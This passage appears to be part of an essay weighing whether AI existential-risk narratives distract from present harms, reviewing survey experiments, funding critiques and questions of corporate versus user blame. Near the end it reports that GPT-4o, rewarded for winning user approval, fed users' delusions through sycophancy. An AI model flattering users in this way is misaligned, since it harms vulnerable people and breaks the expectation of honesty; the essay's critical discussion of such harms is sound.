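Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction claim in three survey experiments with 10,800 people. The first surveyed 3,000 Americans in February 2024, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and the third 4,800 Americans in June. Randomly chosen groups read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

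Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were and how much impact they would have. Compared with the control group, people who had read about existential risks gave these ratings:

| Rating | Change | Clear after correction for multiple tests? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI can cause existential harm (1–5), February | +0.28 | Yes |
| AI can cause existential harm (1–5), June | +0.25 | Yes |
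| AI can cause immediate harm (1–5), February | +0.18 | Yes |
| AI can cause immediate harm (1–5), June | +0.12 | No |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10), May | −0.42 | Borderline |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10), June | +0.11 | No |

The fall of 0.42 points in May is the only sign of distraction among these results, and it did not recur in the larger June experiment. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the June result is still compatible with a fall of up to about 0.2 points. Across all the groups in June, people rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones. These results give good reason to reject the idea that a few alarming headlines make people stop caring about present harms.

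The experiments don't show what happens when people have to choose between long-term and present risks. A participant can rate both at nine out of ten, but a foundation can't spend the same grant twice, and a legislature has time for only so many bills. On a real front page, a story about extinction may also displace one about a teenager's suicide, and a comparison with a control group that read no headlines doesn't capture that loss. Hoes was careful in a University of Zurich statement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones.

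Many critics worry about institutions. According to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), the usual complaint is that the focus on existential risk diverts talent, funding and attention from harms that fall mostly on marginalised people. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's finding does not settle questions about funding and regulation.

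Swoboda and colleagues examine the claim that talk of existential risk helps AI companies by attracting investment. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT's success could explain both the increase and the fear of existential risk. They find no evidence that the fear caused the investment. Their argument is reasonable, though one of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter.

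The AI Futures Project estimated that papers on issues such as bias and fairness outnumbered papers on catastrophic misalignment by at least ten to one at major AI conferences, which suggests that existential risk had not taken over research by 2025. The group has a stake in this dispute, and its estimate can't rule out distraction, since the ratio might have been twenty to one if nobody had mentioned extinction. Research on bias also does little to help someone in a delusional spiral. Researchers could test the distraction claim properly by tracking what funders and lawmakers did before and after existential risk became prominent, and comparing them with similar institutions that paid it less attention.

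Concern about present harms, such as chatbots' effects on teenagers, may even help campaigners who want action on future ones, such as extinction. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and reports that concern about AI rises when messages deal with jobs, relationships and mental health, whereas warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public engagement.

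### Whether to blame the technology

The sufficiency claim is about what a chatbot can contribute to, not who is at fault. It can therefore be true even if, as another objection holds, companies and users cause these harms and blaming a chatbot is like blaming a car for a drunk driver. The car still contributes to the crash, and we can require better brakes while also prosecuting the driver.

Gebru and colleagues agree with much of the objection. They write that accountability lies "not with the artifacts but with their builders", and they warn that describing software as a mind encourages misplaced trust and hides the people who made the decisions. Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison of a chatbot to a treacherous friend risks this, because it draws attention to the chatbot's character and away from the company that chose how to train it and released it.

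A company's responsibility for harm depends partly on what it could have known and prevented. OpenAI almost certainly did not intend GPT-4o to feed delusions, but it decided to reward the model for winning users' approval and released the April update without testing it for sycophancy. A failure to control what a model learns can therefore also be a management failure. Companies are less responsible when propagandists deliberately bypass their safeguards, though they can still make this harder.

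Blaming users is most reasonable for disinformation, where the user intends to deceive. It is a poor response when a sleepless person is losing touch with reality, because the illness impairs the judgment we would be asking them to use. Their friends and doctors may be able to help, but they usually can't see the conversation.
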